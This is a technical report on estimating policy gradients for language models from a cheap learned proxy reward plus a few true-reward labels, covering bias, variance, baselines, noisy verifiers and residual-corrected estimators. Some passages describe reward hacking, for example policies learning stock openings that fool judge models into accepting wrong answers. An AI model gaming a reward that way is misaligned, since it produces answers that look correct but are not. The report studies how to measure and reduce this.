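# Using a learned proxy reward together with the true reward in policy-gradient estimates

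## The policy gradient and its two rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, and training adjusts it to make high-reward actions more probable. When the policy is a language model, the action is usually a whole answer y to a prompt x, and the reward is a single number that rates the answer's quality. Policy-gradient methods adjust the model by using sampled answers to estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the average reward.

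A developer may want answers that a careful expert would rate highly after an hour's reading. But training often takes thousands or millions of batches of answers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and no expert can read them all. So developers train a second model to predict the expert's rating, and the policy learns from the predictions. The true reward, r(x, y), is the score the developer wants to maximise, and it is slow or expensive to observe. The proxy reward, r̃(x, y), is the second model's prediction of the true reward, and it takes little compute. The difference e = r̃ − r is the proxy error, and one observation of r for one sampled answer is a true-reward label.

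Much of the literature assumes that r is unavailable during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this assumption, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the hope behind the usual practice of training on a proxy, which is that raising the average of a good proxy should also raise the average true reward. The same paper counts many automatic checkers as proxies. A checker for mathematics typically doesn't check the intermediate steps and can parse the final answer incorrectly, and unit tests for code catch only some faults. This report considers a milder case, in which r is expensive but the budget covers some labels. The developer then has a few true rewards and many less reliable proxy rewards, and has to decide how to use both.

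### From the objective to an estimate

Write θ for the policy's parameters and πθ(y|x) for the probability that the policy answers x with y. The objective is the average true reward,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where x comes from a fixed distribution of prompts and y from the policy. Training climbs J in small steps along its gradient, ∇θJ. Nobody can compute this gradient exactly, because it involves every answer the model could possibly give. The standard way round the problem goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named his family of algorithms REINFORCE. For one prompt, with Σ running over all possible answers and the arguments (x, y) left out, the derivation is a single line:

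∇θ Σ πθ r = Σ r ∇θπθ = Σ πθ r ∇θ log πθ = E[r s].

The first step moves the derivative inside the sum and past r, which does not depend on θ. The second uses the identity ∇θ log πθ = ∇θπθ / πθ. The vector s = ∇θ log πθ(y|x) is called the score, though it does not grade the answer. It gives the direction in parameter space that makes the answer y more probable. The result is an average over answers the policy produces, so we can estimate it by sampling. The REINFORCE estimator draws N answers, multiplies each answer's reward by its score, and takes the mean.

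For a model that writes one token at a time, the score is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities, which ordinary training software already computes. The reward only multiplies the score and is never differentiated, so it can come from an expert's verdict, a unit test or a neural network.

The derivation requires regularity conditions, and the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where it fails. If x is uniform between 0 and θ, the slope of its mean with respect to θ is 1/2, but the score formula gives −1/2 because changing θ also changes the range of possible values. A language model with the usual softmax output avoids this problem because it gives every token sequence some probability, whatever its parameters. A more practical condition is that the prompts must come from the distribution in the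 objective for the estimate of ∇θJ to be correct on average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the sample average for one fixed prompt is correct on average only for that prompt's own gradient.

One more property of the score matters for almost everything that follows. Its mean under the policy is zero:

E[s] = Σ πθ ∇θ log πθ = Σ ∇θπθ = ∇θ Σ πθ = ∇θ 1 = 0.

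The answers' probabilities sum to one for any θ, so a change in θ that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely by the same total.

### Two answers

We can check all of this by hand in a small example. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible answers, A and B, and the policy has one parameter θ, with π(A) = σ(θ), where σ(θ) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) is the logistic function. At θ = 0, each answer has probability 0.5. The expert gives r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 0. The proxy gives r̃(A) = 0.6 and r̃(B) = 0.9, so it ranks the answers in the wrong order.

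Williams worked out the score for exactly this kind of unit. It is 1 − π(A) when the output is A and −π(A) when the output is B, here +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero as they should. The true gradient is

0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Direct differentiation agrees: J is just σ(θ), and its slope at θ = 0 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

### Bias and variance

The error in a gradient estimate ĝ computed from random samples comes from bias and variance. The bias is E[ĝ] − ∇θJ, the error that would remain after averaging infinitely many such estimates. The variance is the expected squared distance between ĝ and its mean, which measures how much the estimate varies from batch to batch. The expected squared error is the squared length of the bias plus the variance.

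With one labelled answer, the REINFORCE estimate in the two-answer case is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 if the policy produces A, and 0 if it produces B. Neither value equals the true gradient of 0.25, but their average does, so the bias is zero. The variance is 0.0625, which gives a standard deviation of 0.25, as large as the gradient itself. Averaging over n independent labelled answers divides the variance by n, so 100 labels reduce the standard deviation to 0.025. Averaging more samples from a biased estimator also reduces its variance, but leaves its bias unchanged.

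Mohamed and colleagues say that unbiasedness is always preferable, because the standard guarantees that stochastic optimisation converges depend on it, though biased estimators can be useful if handled with more care. Low variance lets the optimiser take larger steps, and it may then need fewer of them. The two goals conflict when an easily computed proxy r̃ is available, since r̃ can score every sampled answer while r covers only a few.

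### A baseline that cannot do harm on average

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient, but it can greatly increase the variance of plain REINFORCE estimates. Suppose the expert adds 100 points to every rating, so that A earns 101 and B earns 100. A is still better by one point and the gradient is still 0.25, but the single-answer estimates are now 50.5 and −50, and their variance has risen from 0.0625 to about 2,525.

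The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward before multiplying by the score. The mean does not move. For a given prompt b(x) is a fixed number, so

E[(r − b(x)) s] = E[r s] − b(x) E[s] = E[r s].

This argument does not depend on how accurate b(x) is. The baseline may come from a careful estimate of the policy's average reward, an outdated estimate, or a proxy that ranks the answers in the wrong order. In the two-answer case, the policy's average proxy reward is 0.75, while its average true reward is 0.5. The table gives the single-answer estimates for several baselines.

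| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (none) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 (average true reward) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 (average proxy reward) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
| 2 (a wild guess) | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

A proxy that prefers the worse answer still cuts the variance to a quarter, because the baseline only has to be at roughly the right level. The last row shows that a bad enough baseline makes the estimate much noisier than having none, so the developer needs more labels. The variance disappears completely in the second row only because this case is tiny and symmetric. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) says that, in general, the standard near-optimal baseline is the policy's average true reward on the prompt, called its value function.

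The baseline b(x) must not depend on the answer whose log-probability gradient it multiplies. Williams required the baseline to be independent of the current output, given the input and the weights. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* states the rule for prompts and answers, allowing a baseline to use the prompt and anything else that is independent of the sampled answer given the prompt. A developer can therefore use the average of r̃ over other, separately drawn answers to the same prompt. Subtracting r̃(x, y), the prediction for the sampled answer itself, breaks the rule and shifts the mean of the gradient estimate unless another term restores it.

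Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, draws K answers to a prompt and subtracts the mean reward of all K from each answer's reward. Each answer's baseline therefore includes its own reward, which biases the gradient estimate. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) avoids this bias by using the mean of the other K − 1 rewards. *Le Critique* (2026) treats the GRPO bias as a minor problem, and the algebra supports this, since subtracting the full group mean gives (K − 1)/K times the leave-one-out result. With four answers, the expected gradient points in the right direction but has three quarters of its proper length, which a larger step size can correct. However, GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains. That divisor differs from group to group, so the full GRPO estimate is not a constant rescaling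 of the leave-one-out estimate.

### Training the proxy, and why labels run short

A reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model after its supervised training, with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this construction. If experts give ratings, the training is ordinary regression: adjust r̃ until its squared error on the rated answers is small. If they give comparisons, saying only which of two answers is better, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

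σ(r̃(x, y₁) − r̃(x, y₂)).

Training then raises the probability of the choices the experts made. The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward changes no predicted preference, as Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* shows with a toy model. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of r̃. The unknown constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the score has mean zero, but it can add variance, as the extra 100 points did.

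Ratings have the advantage of being direct observations of r on a fixed scale. Paul Christiano described a drawback of ratings in *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the website Arbital. Judges may want to become stricter as a system improves. Absolute scores would then need continual readjustment, but the same model of comparisons could still be used.

The essay is mainly about the supply of human judgements. In image classification, one set of labelled pictures can train any number of models. But when a system answers questions in free text, a person has to judge that system's own answers, and those answers change during training, so old labels go out of date and someone has to keep paying for new ones. Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict the human ratings while the question-answering system learns from the evaluator. He called the idea straightforward in a sense but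 suspected that making it work well would be hard.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) stated the problem more formally as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing on an informal essay by one of its authors. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose owner wants the office to pass a few hours of close inspection, though in training it is only practical to glance for visible dirt. The learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, chosen at random or at its own request, but is evaluated on all of them. The obvious method is to discard the unlabelled episodes, which the paper predicts would be very slow. If the developer labels a random tenth of the sampled answers and discards the rest, the gradient estimate stays unbiased but has ten times the variance it would have with full labelling. The goal is to find methods that learn almost as fast as if every episode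 were labelled. The paper describes finding proxies that predict the reward, and learning the conditions under which they do, as an important subtask.

Learned proxies soon worked in at least some settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot movement without access to the reward function. They instead used human comparisons of short clips, which covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

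For language models, the comparisons typically involve pairs of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so the proxy has learned from the kind of answers that policy gives. A frozen copy of this earlier policy, πref, serves as the reference policy for measuring how far training has moved the model. The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)) from the reward. The average of this log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the proxy is likely to be accurate, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

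### Where the proxy can enter

With r on a few answers and r̃ on all of them, the proxy can enter the gradient estimate at several points.

- It can stand in place of r, so that the estimate averages r̃ s over all sampled answers. This is the usual practice in training from human feedback. It needs no true-reward labels during the policy update, and it is unbiased only if the proxy error times the score averages to zero.
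- It can stand beside r with a correction. The estimate averages r̃ s over all answers and adds the average of (r − r̃) s over the labelled ones, which removes the bias if the labelled answers are a random sample.
- It can supply the baseline b(x), where its errors affect the variance and leave the mean alone.
- It can choose the samples, deciding which answers go to the expert or which ones the policy trains on. A choice that depends on the answer makes the selected answers an unfair sample of the policy's output, and the estimate then needs weights to undo the selection.

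## What happens when the proxy replaces the true reward

Suppose a developer scores every sampled answer with the proxy and pays for no true-reward labels. The estimator is then the average of r̃ s. Since r̃ = r + e, its mean has two parts:

E[r̃ s] = E[r s] + E[e s] = ∇θJ + E[e s].

The second part is the bias, and there are two useful ways to write it. The proxy stays fixed while the policy takes a step, so e does not depend on θ, and the derivation that turned ∇θE[r] into E[r s] works for e as well. The bias is therefore ∇θE[e], the gradient of the average proxy error. And because the score has mean zero on every prompt,

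E[e s] = E[e s] − E[e] E[s] = Cov(e, s).

The first form shows that training on r̃ is gradient ascent on J + E[e], so an answer that the proxy overrates by one point raises the objective as much as an answer that is really one point better. The second form shows that errors bias the gradient only if they are correlated with the score, which is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters.

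In the two-answer example the proxy errors are 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for A and 0.9 − 0 = +0.9 for B. The proxy gradient is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.075,

against a true gradient of 0.25. The sign is wrong, so a step along the proxy gradient makes the worse answer more probable. The covariance gives the gap between the two gradients directly: 0.5 × (−0.4) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.325.

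### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

For this one-parameter policy, the proxy gradient equals π(A) π(B) (r̃(A) − r̃(B)), so only the difference between the two proxy rewards matters. If the proxy overrates both answers by 10 points, the gradient is unchanged. The gradient is also unchanged if the offset differs from prompt to prompt, for example if the proxy rates every answer to a medical question two points too high. Such an offset acts like a baseline b(x) and drops out for the same reason.

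Independent noise also cancels on average. If the proxy adds a fresh random draw η to each reward, with mean zero for every prompt and answer, then E[η s] = 0. Human raters who vary from day to day make errors partly of this kind, as do language-model judges that sample their verdicts. A frozen reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and answer, so its error is a fixed function of x and y, not independent noise.

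To see which fixed errors survive, take a softmax policy with a separate parameter for every answer k. The score for that parameter is 1 − πk if the policy produces k and −πk otherwise, and the bias works out as

πk (ek − ē),

where ē is the policy's average proxy error on the prompt. Training pushes up each answer whose error is above average, in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. A proxy can be wildly wrong about an answer with probability one in a million and hardly disturb the current gradient. For this fully flexible policy, the bias is zero only if the error is the same for all the answers the policy gives.

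A neural network has far fewer parameters than possible answers, and changing one parameter affects many answers at once. The bias therefore depends on the pattern of the proxy's errors as well as their size. If there are M equally likely answers, and their errors are fixed but were each drawn independently at random with standard deviation σ, the bias has a typical length of σ/√M times the typical length of the score. With 10,000 answers, that is σ/100 times the typical length of the score. But if the errors are tied to a feature, such as when the proxy overrates long answers, the errors on all answers with that feature push the shared parameters the same way, and having more answers does not reduce the bias.

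### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a proxy by its mean squared error or accuracy on held-out labels, but neither determines the bias of the gradient estimate. A few alternative proxies for the two-answer case show this.

| r̃(A), r̃(B) | Errors on A, B | Mean squared error | Proxy gradient | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
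| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 0.6, 0.9 | −0.4, +0.9 | 0.485 | −0.075 | −0.325 |
| 11, 10 | +10, +10 | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first three proxies have the same mean squared error, but one gives the true gradient, one gives a gradient of zero, and one gives twice the true gradient. The last proxy's error is 400 times larger, but it introduces no bias.

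Mean squared error does put a ceiling on the bias, however. For any direction u of unit length in parameter space, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|u · E[e s]| ≤ √Var(e) × √(uᵀFu),

where F = E[s sᵀ] is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities. The length of the bias is therefore at most √(Var(e) λ), with λ the largest eigenvalue of F. Var(e) here can be the variance among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, since prompt offsets cancel. In the two-answer example the error has a standard deviation of 0.65 and F is 0.25, so the bound is 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325, which is exactly the bias. With only two answers the error and the score are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, and the bound is always exact. With many answers it is usually loose.

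Var(e) can't exceed the mean squared error, so the bias vanishes as that error approaches zero. But the mean is taken over the current policy's answers, so a low error on the reference policy's answers guarantees little once the policy has moved away from it. A later section follows this effect over many steps.

The bound also gives a rough test of whether a single update helps. If the bias is smaller in norm than the true gradient ∇θJ, it can't cancel or reverse that gradient, so a small enough step along the proxy gradient raises the true reward. A mediocre proxy may pass this test early in training, when ∇θJ is large. Near the optimum, ∇θJ shrinks towards zero but the bias may not, so the same proxy can fail.

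### Noise, bias and the price of a label

*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of these results for agents that act over many steps. The paper mainly studies agents trained in a learned simulator with a learned reward model, but its results on noisy rewards hold for REINFORCE in general.

Their Theorem 2 concerns an agent that takes H steps per episode and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The learner averages K independent episodes. Each observed reward equals the true reward plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The gradient estimate is then unbiased, and its variance is at most

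V₀ + σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²),

where V₀ is the variance without noise and W² is the expected value of the largest squared score length in an episode. The proof holds an episode fixed and averages over the noise. The mean doesn't move, and since the noise at one step is independent of the noise at another, their contributions to the variance simply add. Both V₀ and the noise term shrink as 1/K.

For a language model that receives one reward for a whole answer, the noise term is exactly σ² E[‖s‖²]/K. If the expert's ratings in the two-answer example have a random error with standard deviation 0.5, the single-answer variance doubles from 0.0625 to 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125. The developer can offset this by buying twice as many ratings.

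Systematic error has no such remedy. In Proposition 2, Timor and colleagues add a fixed bias function to the reward and find that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

(single-episode variance)/K + ‖∇θB‖²,

where B is the expected discounted sum of the reward bias. The second term doesn't contain K. For the proxy in the two-answer example, the expected squared error with n answers is 0.1406/n + 0.1056. A single true-reward label has an expected squared error of 0.0625, so one label beats any number of proxy scores. Variance reduction only hides the problem. If the developer subtracts the average proxy reward of 0.75 as a baseline, the estimate is −0.075 whether the policy produces A or B. The estimator now has zero variance and gives the wrong sign every time.

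When the cheaper reward is merely noisier, the developer faces a question of price. Let c be the cost of the reward annotations for one episode and σ²(c) the noise variance that this price buys. A budget of size B pays for K = B/c episodes, and substituting this into Theorem 2 makes the noise term proportional to

Φ(c) = c σ²(c).

By Corollary 2, the best price is the one that minimises Φ. It depends on how quickly noise falls as the price rises, and the paper works through three cost curves.

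- If σ²(c) = A/cᵖ, then Φ is proportional to c^(1−p). For p above 1 the developer should buy the most accurate labels available, and for p below 1 the cheapest. At p = 1 the price makes no difference. Averaging several independent raters is the p = 1 case, since four raters cost four times as much as one and cut the variance to a quarter.
- If noise falls in a straight line from σ₀² to zero at a price cmax, then Φ is a parabola that vanishes at both ends and peaks in the middle. With σ₀² = 1 and cmax = $100, a $50 label gives Φ = 25 and a $10 label gives 9, while a $100 label gives 0. The half-price label is the worst buy.
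- If some noise remains at any price, σ²(c) = σ²floor + A/c, then Φ rises steadily with c and the cheapest labels win.

Φ covers only the variance that the noise adds. The noise-free part, V₀, also falls as K grows, so including it favours cheap labels further and breaks the tie at p = 1. But the budget covers only annotations. Generating answers also costs money, which limits how many nearly worthless labels the developer should buy. Timor and colleagues test other parts of their theory numerically, but not this one. The assumption of zero-mean noise is a more serious restriction. A language-model judge at a thousandth of the expert's price may also make systematic errors, and then the comparison must include ‖∇θB‖², which more cheap labels do not reduce.

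### Binary verifiers

For mathematics or code the true reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the proxy is an automatic verifier that also returns 1 or 0. Two numbers describe its errors. The false-positive rate ρ0 is the probability that it accepts an incorrect answer, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer then has an average proxy reward of 1 − ρ1 and an incorrect one has ρ0, or in one formula,

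E[r̃ | r] = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) r + ρ0.

If the rates are the same for all prompts and answers, ρ0 is a constant and cancels. The expected proxy gradient is

(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) ∇θJ,

which is shorter than the true gradient but points the same way. With ρ0 = 10% and ρ1 = 20%, the gradient in the two-answer example is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. If the rates add up to one, the verdicts carry no information and the gradient vanishes. If they add up to more than one, it reverses.

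This result holds only if the verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct. If the error rates also vary with the prompt, but with nothing else, each prompt's gradient keeps its direction, but prompts with a reliable verifier get more weight than the developer intended. Because prompts share parameters, this can reverse the sign of the average gradient. For example, suppose two equally common prompts have true gradients of 0.20 and −0.24 for some parameter, which average −0.02. If 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 is 0.95 on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, the expected proxy gradient is 0.5 × (0.19 − 0.12) = +0.035.

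Verifier error rates that vary with the answer can reverse the gradient even on a single prompt. Suppose the verifier rejects the correct answer A 95% of the time because of its format, and accepts the incorrect answer B 10% of the time. The average proxy reward is then 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, and the gradient is −0.0125.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that real verifiers make errors of this kind. In earlier studies it cites, language models acting as judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of incorrect answers when the answer opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". The proxy gradient pushes a policy to learn such openings, even though they don't make its answers correct. Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite error, rejecting correct answers written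 in an unexpected format or an equivalent algebraic form. One analysis of a mathematics dataset found that over 38% of the answers a rule-based system had marked wrong were correct.

That 38% is a share of the rejected answers, so it isn't ρ1. If the checker has no false positives, a 38% share corresponds to a false-negative rate of about 15% when the policy gets 80% of its answers right, and about 61% when it gets half of them right.

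### Correcting for known error rates

When a developer knows constant rates ρ0 and ρ1, the formula for E[r̃ | r] can be solved for r. The corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1),

and its average, given the answer, is the true reward. With rates of 10% and 20%, an acceptance counts as 1.286 and a rejection as −0.143. For the correct answer the average is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1, and for the incorrect one it is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The expected gradient returns to 0.25.

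*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) adapted this correction to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where Natarajan and colleagues had used it in 2013 for wrongly labelled training data. The paper also extends it to rewards with more than two levels. Its confusion matrix C lists the probability that each true level appears as each observed level. If C is invertible and R is the column of possible rewards, the corrected rewards are C⁻¹R.

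The confusion matrix matters more when there are several reward levels, because errors that depend only on the true reward can reverse a preference. Suppose a judge grades answers 0, 0.5 or 1, and makes no mistakes except that it gives a 0 to 60% of the answers that deserve a 1. Perfect answers then average 0.4 and mediocre ones 0.5, so training on the raw grades favours mediocre answers. Correcting the grades with the inverse of the matrix replaces each observed 1 with 2.5, and perfect answers average 1 again. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the confusion-matrix model to continuous rewards, including perturbations that change which policy is optimal.

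The correction increases variance. For a given answer, r̂ has variance ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)², where ρ is ρ1 if the answer is correct and ρ0 if it is incorrect. In the two-answer example, the single-answer gradient variance is 0.0625 with true labels, about twice that (0.126) with error rates of 10% and 20%, and 25 times that (1.56) with both rates at 40%. Wang and colleagues prove a matching bound for a form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. The number of samples grows by a factor of at most order 1/det(C)², where det(C) is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 for binary rewards. In their experiments on five Atari games, the corrected rewards improved the average score of a standard policy-gradient algorithm by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

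Knowing the rates is harder. Wang and colleagues estimate C by observing the reward for the same state and action repeatedly and comparing the observations. That requires fresh noise each time, but a rule-based checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Some assumption about the errors is also unavoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that any agent can be misled if nothing restricts how the reward is corrupted.

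In the binary case, subtracting ρ0 amounts to subtracting a constant baseline, and dividing by 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 amounts to taking larger steps. If the developer plugs in wrong but constant rates, the expected gradient still points in the right direction. The division scales signal and noise alike, so it isn't the real source of the extra variance. With constant binary error rates, an uncorrected verifier with a good baseline and a suitable step size therefore does just as well for plain REINFORCE. The correction helps when the rates differ between prompts and the developer knows how, or when the objective includes another term, such as a KL penalty, that the verifier's errors don't shrink.

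### The experiments of Cai and colleagues

Cai and colleagues tried two corrections on language models trained to solve mathematics problems. The backward correction is r̂, and the forward correction multiplies the score of each accepted answer by ρ1 and of each rejected answer by −(1 − ρ1). The forward weights average zero for correct answers and −(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) for incorrect ones, so the expected gradient comes entirely from making incorrect answers less likely. The forward correction needs only ρ1, which is useful because ρ0 is often harder to estimate. Its weight equals r̃ minus the constant 1 − ρ1, so in plain REINFORCE it has the same expected gradient as the uncorrected verifier. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters with finite batches, clipped updates and a KL penalty.

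Cai and colleagues trained with GRPO, which standardises rewards within each group. This undoes any shift or rescaling, so feeding either corrected quantity into ordinary GRPO reproduces the uncorrected update almost exactly. They therefore left out the group standardisation. For the backward correction they used a leave-one-out baseline and a fixed or slowly changing scale, and for the forward correction they used no group baseline.

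The first experiment flipped clean rewards at random with ρ0 = 10% and ρ1 = 20%. Both corrections beat uncorrected training on the average of six mathematics benchmarks and came close to training on clean rewards. Surprisingly, uncorrected training lowered a three-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%. With either correction, the score stayed at about 61%.

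Constant error rates should only shorten the expected gradient, so the theory above doesn't predict a collapse like that. GRPO's standardisation may be part of the explanation. When all eight answers in a group are incorrect, clean rewards produce no update. With ρ0 = 10%, the verifier has a 57% chance of accepting at least one. If it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of about 2.6, more than a correct answer gets in a group where half are right. These updates average to zero, but they add a lot of noise. The corrected methods drop the standardisation as well as changing the reward, and the reported comparisons don't separate the effects of the two changes.

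The sensitivity tests, in which Cai and colleagues supplied wrong noise rates, fit this reading. The forward correction gave nearly the same results across a range of values around the true ρ1. The backward correction still performed well when they understated the noise, but it got worse when they overstated the noise, which inflates every update.

In a second experiment, Cai and colleagues violated the assumption of constant rates by making ρ1 depend on the answer's format, at 5% for low-risk formats and 45% for high-risk ones. They set ρ0 to 20%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 20.3% of problems before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The violation was fairly mild, since the verifier still accepted 55% of correct answers in the high-risk formats, against 20% of incorrect answers. Correct answers therefore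 received more reward on average in every format. The experiment doesn't test the case in which an answer's style affects its reward more than its correctness does.

The third experiment used real verifiers. A rule-based checker supplied the main reward, and each answer it rejected had a 10% chance of being rechecked by TinyV, a small language model. The share of rechecked answers that TinyV accepted gave a running estimate of ρ1. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the six benchmarks.

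| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | TinyV as judge | Rule plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based reward by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models. But when the models had eight attempts at each problem, two of the four did slightly better with the plain reward. Appeals alone lowered the score on three models, perhaps because TinyV overturned some correct rejections. If so, the estimate of ρ1 is also too high, because it counts every successful appeal as a false negative.

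Cai and colleagues also derive the bias that remains when the verifier's errors depend on more than correctness. It equals the covariance between those errors and the score among equally correct answers, which is the same covariance formula applied within each class. They recommend checking whether superficial features predict the verifier's decisions and, if so, improving the verifier or modeling its reliability case by case.

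A developer who has some true-reward labels can make better use of them by measuring the proxy's average error directly than by estimating ρ0 and ρ1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies the simpler problem of estimating a model's average score from a language-model judge and a small set of human labels. It proves that when the error rates have to be estimated from those same labels, using them to correct the judge's scores gives an estimate with strictly larger variance in large samples than using the labels to measure the judge's average error directly.

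## Combining both rewards without bias

Labels can correct a policy gradient in the same way that they correct an average score, where they measure the proxy's average error. In the gradient, replacing r with r̃ introduces the bias E[e s]. This bias is an average over the policy's own answers, so labelling a random sample of them gives an unbiased estimate, which the developer can subtract.

### The residual-corrected estimator

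Suppose the current policy produces a batch of answers and the expert labels n of them, chosen at random. Let c be a fixed number, and let Ĝ be any unbiased estimate of ∇θE[r̃], the gradient of the average proxy reward. The residual-corrected estimator is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ (r − c r̃) s + c Ĝ,

where the sum runs over the labelled answers. Call the sum the residual term. Ĝ is the compensation term, which puts back what the subtraction of r̃ took out. The mean of the whole estimate is

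E[ĝ] = E[r s] − c E[r̃ s] + c ∇θE[r̃] = ∇θJ.

The last step uses the REINFORCE identity for the proxy, E[r̃ s] = ∇θE[r̃]. Under the usual regularity conditions, this identity holds for any fixed function of the prompt and the answer, so the proxy doesn't have to resemble the true reward. The proxy cancels for every value of c, including negative ones.

In the two-answer example the residuals r − r̃ are +0.4 for A and −0.9 for B. With c = 1 the residual term averages

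0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.9) × (−0.5) = 0.325,

and the compensation term is the proxy gradient, −0.075. They sum to 0.25, the true gradient. With c = 0.5 the two contributions are 0.2875 and −0.0375, which also sum to 0.25. A grotesque proxy that gives A −1,000 points and B +1,000 has a gradient of −500, but the residual term then averages 500.25.

At c = 0, the proxy drops out and the estimator is plain REINFORCE on the labelled answers. At c = 1 with a perfect proxy, r̃ matches every label, so every residual is zero. The choice of c affects only the variance, and the next section derives the best value.

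Statisticians call r̃ s a control variate, a correlated quantity that one subtracts from an estimate while adding back its mean. Unlike a baseline b(x), r̃(x, y) needs this compensation because it depends on the sampled answer. With only two answers, the two methods hardly differ, because any quantity with mean zero is then a multiple of the score. At c = 1 with an exact compensation term, the single-answer estimates are 0.125 for A and 0.375 for B, the same as with a baseline of 0.75. With three or more answers, r̃ can also account for differences between answers, which a baseline can't.

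A reward model trained on comparisons works in this scheme without much trouble. Its overall level is arbitrary, but a baseline in each term removes it. Its units may also differ from the expert's points, but c can convert one to the other.

### Prediction-powered inference

The same correction has a history outside reinforcement learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, considered a scientist with a few careful measurements and a great many machine-learning predictions. The scientist could treat the predictions as measurements and risk a biased conclusion, or ignore them and work with a small sample. Their method estimates the average outcome by

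(average prediction over N unlabelled cases) − (average of prediction minus outcome over n labelled cases).

The proxy from the two-answer example gives an average reward of about 0.75 over many answers. If the expert's labels show that it overrates answers by 0.25 on average, the corrected estimate of the average true reward is 0.50. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the measured error the rectifier.

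They extend the method from averages to any parameter that minimises a convex loss. The rectifier is then the average difference between the loss gradient computed from true outcomes and the one computed from predictions. If we replace the loss gradient with reward times score, the rectifier becomes E[(r − r̃) s], the residual term at c = 1. In their setting the population is fixed, but a policy's answers change with θ, so a developer has to keep measuring the residuals during training.

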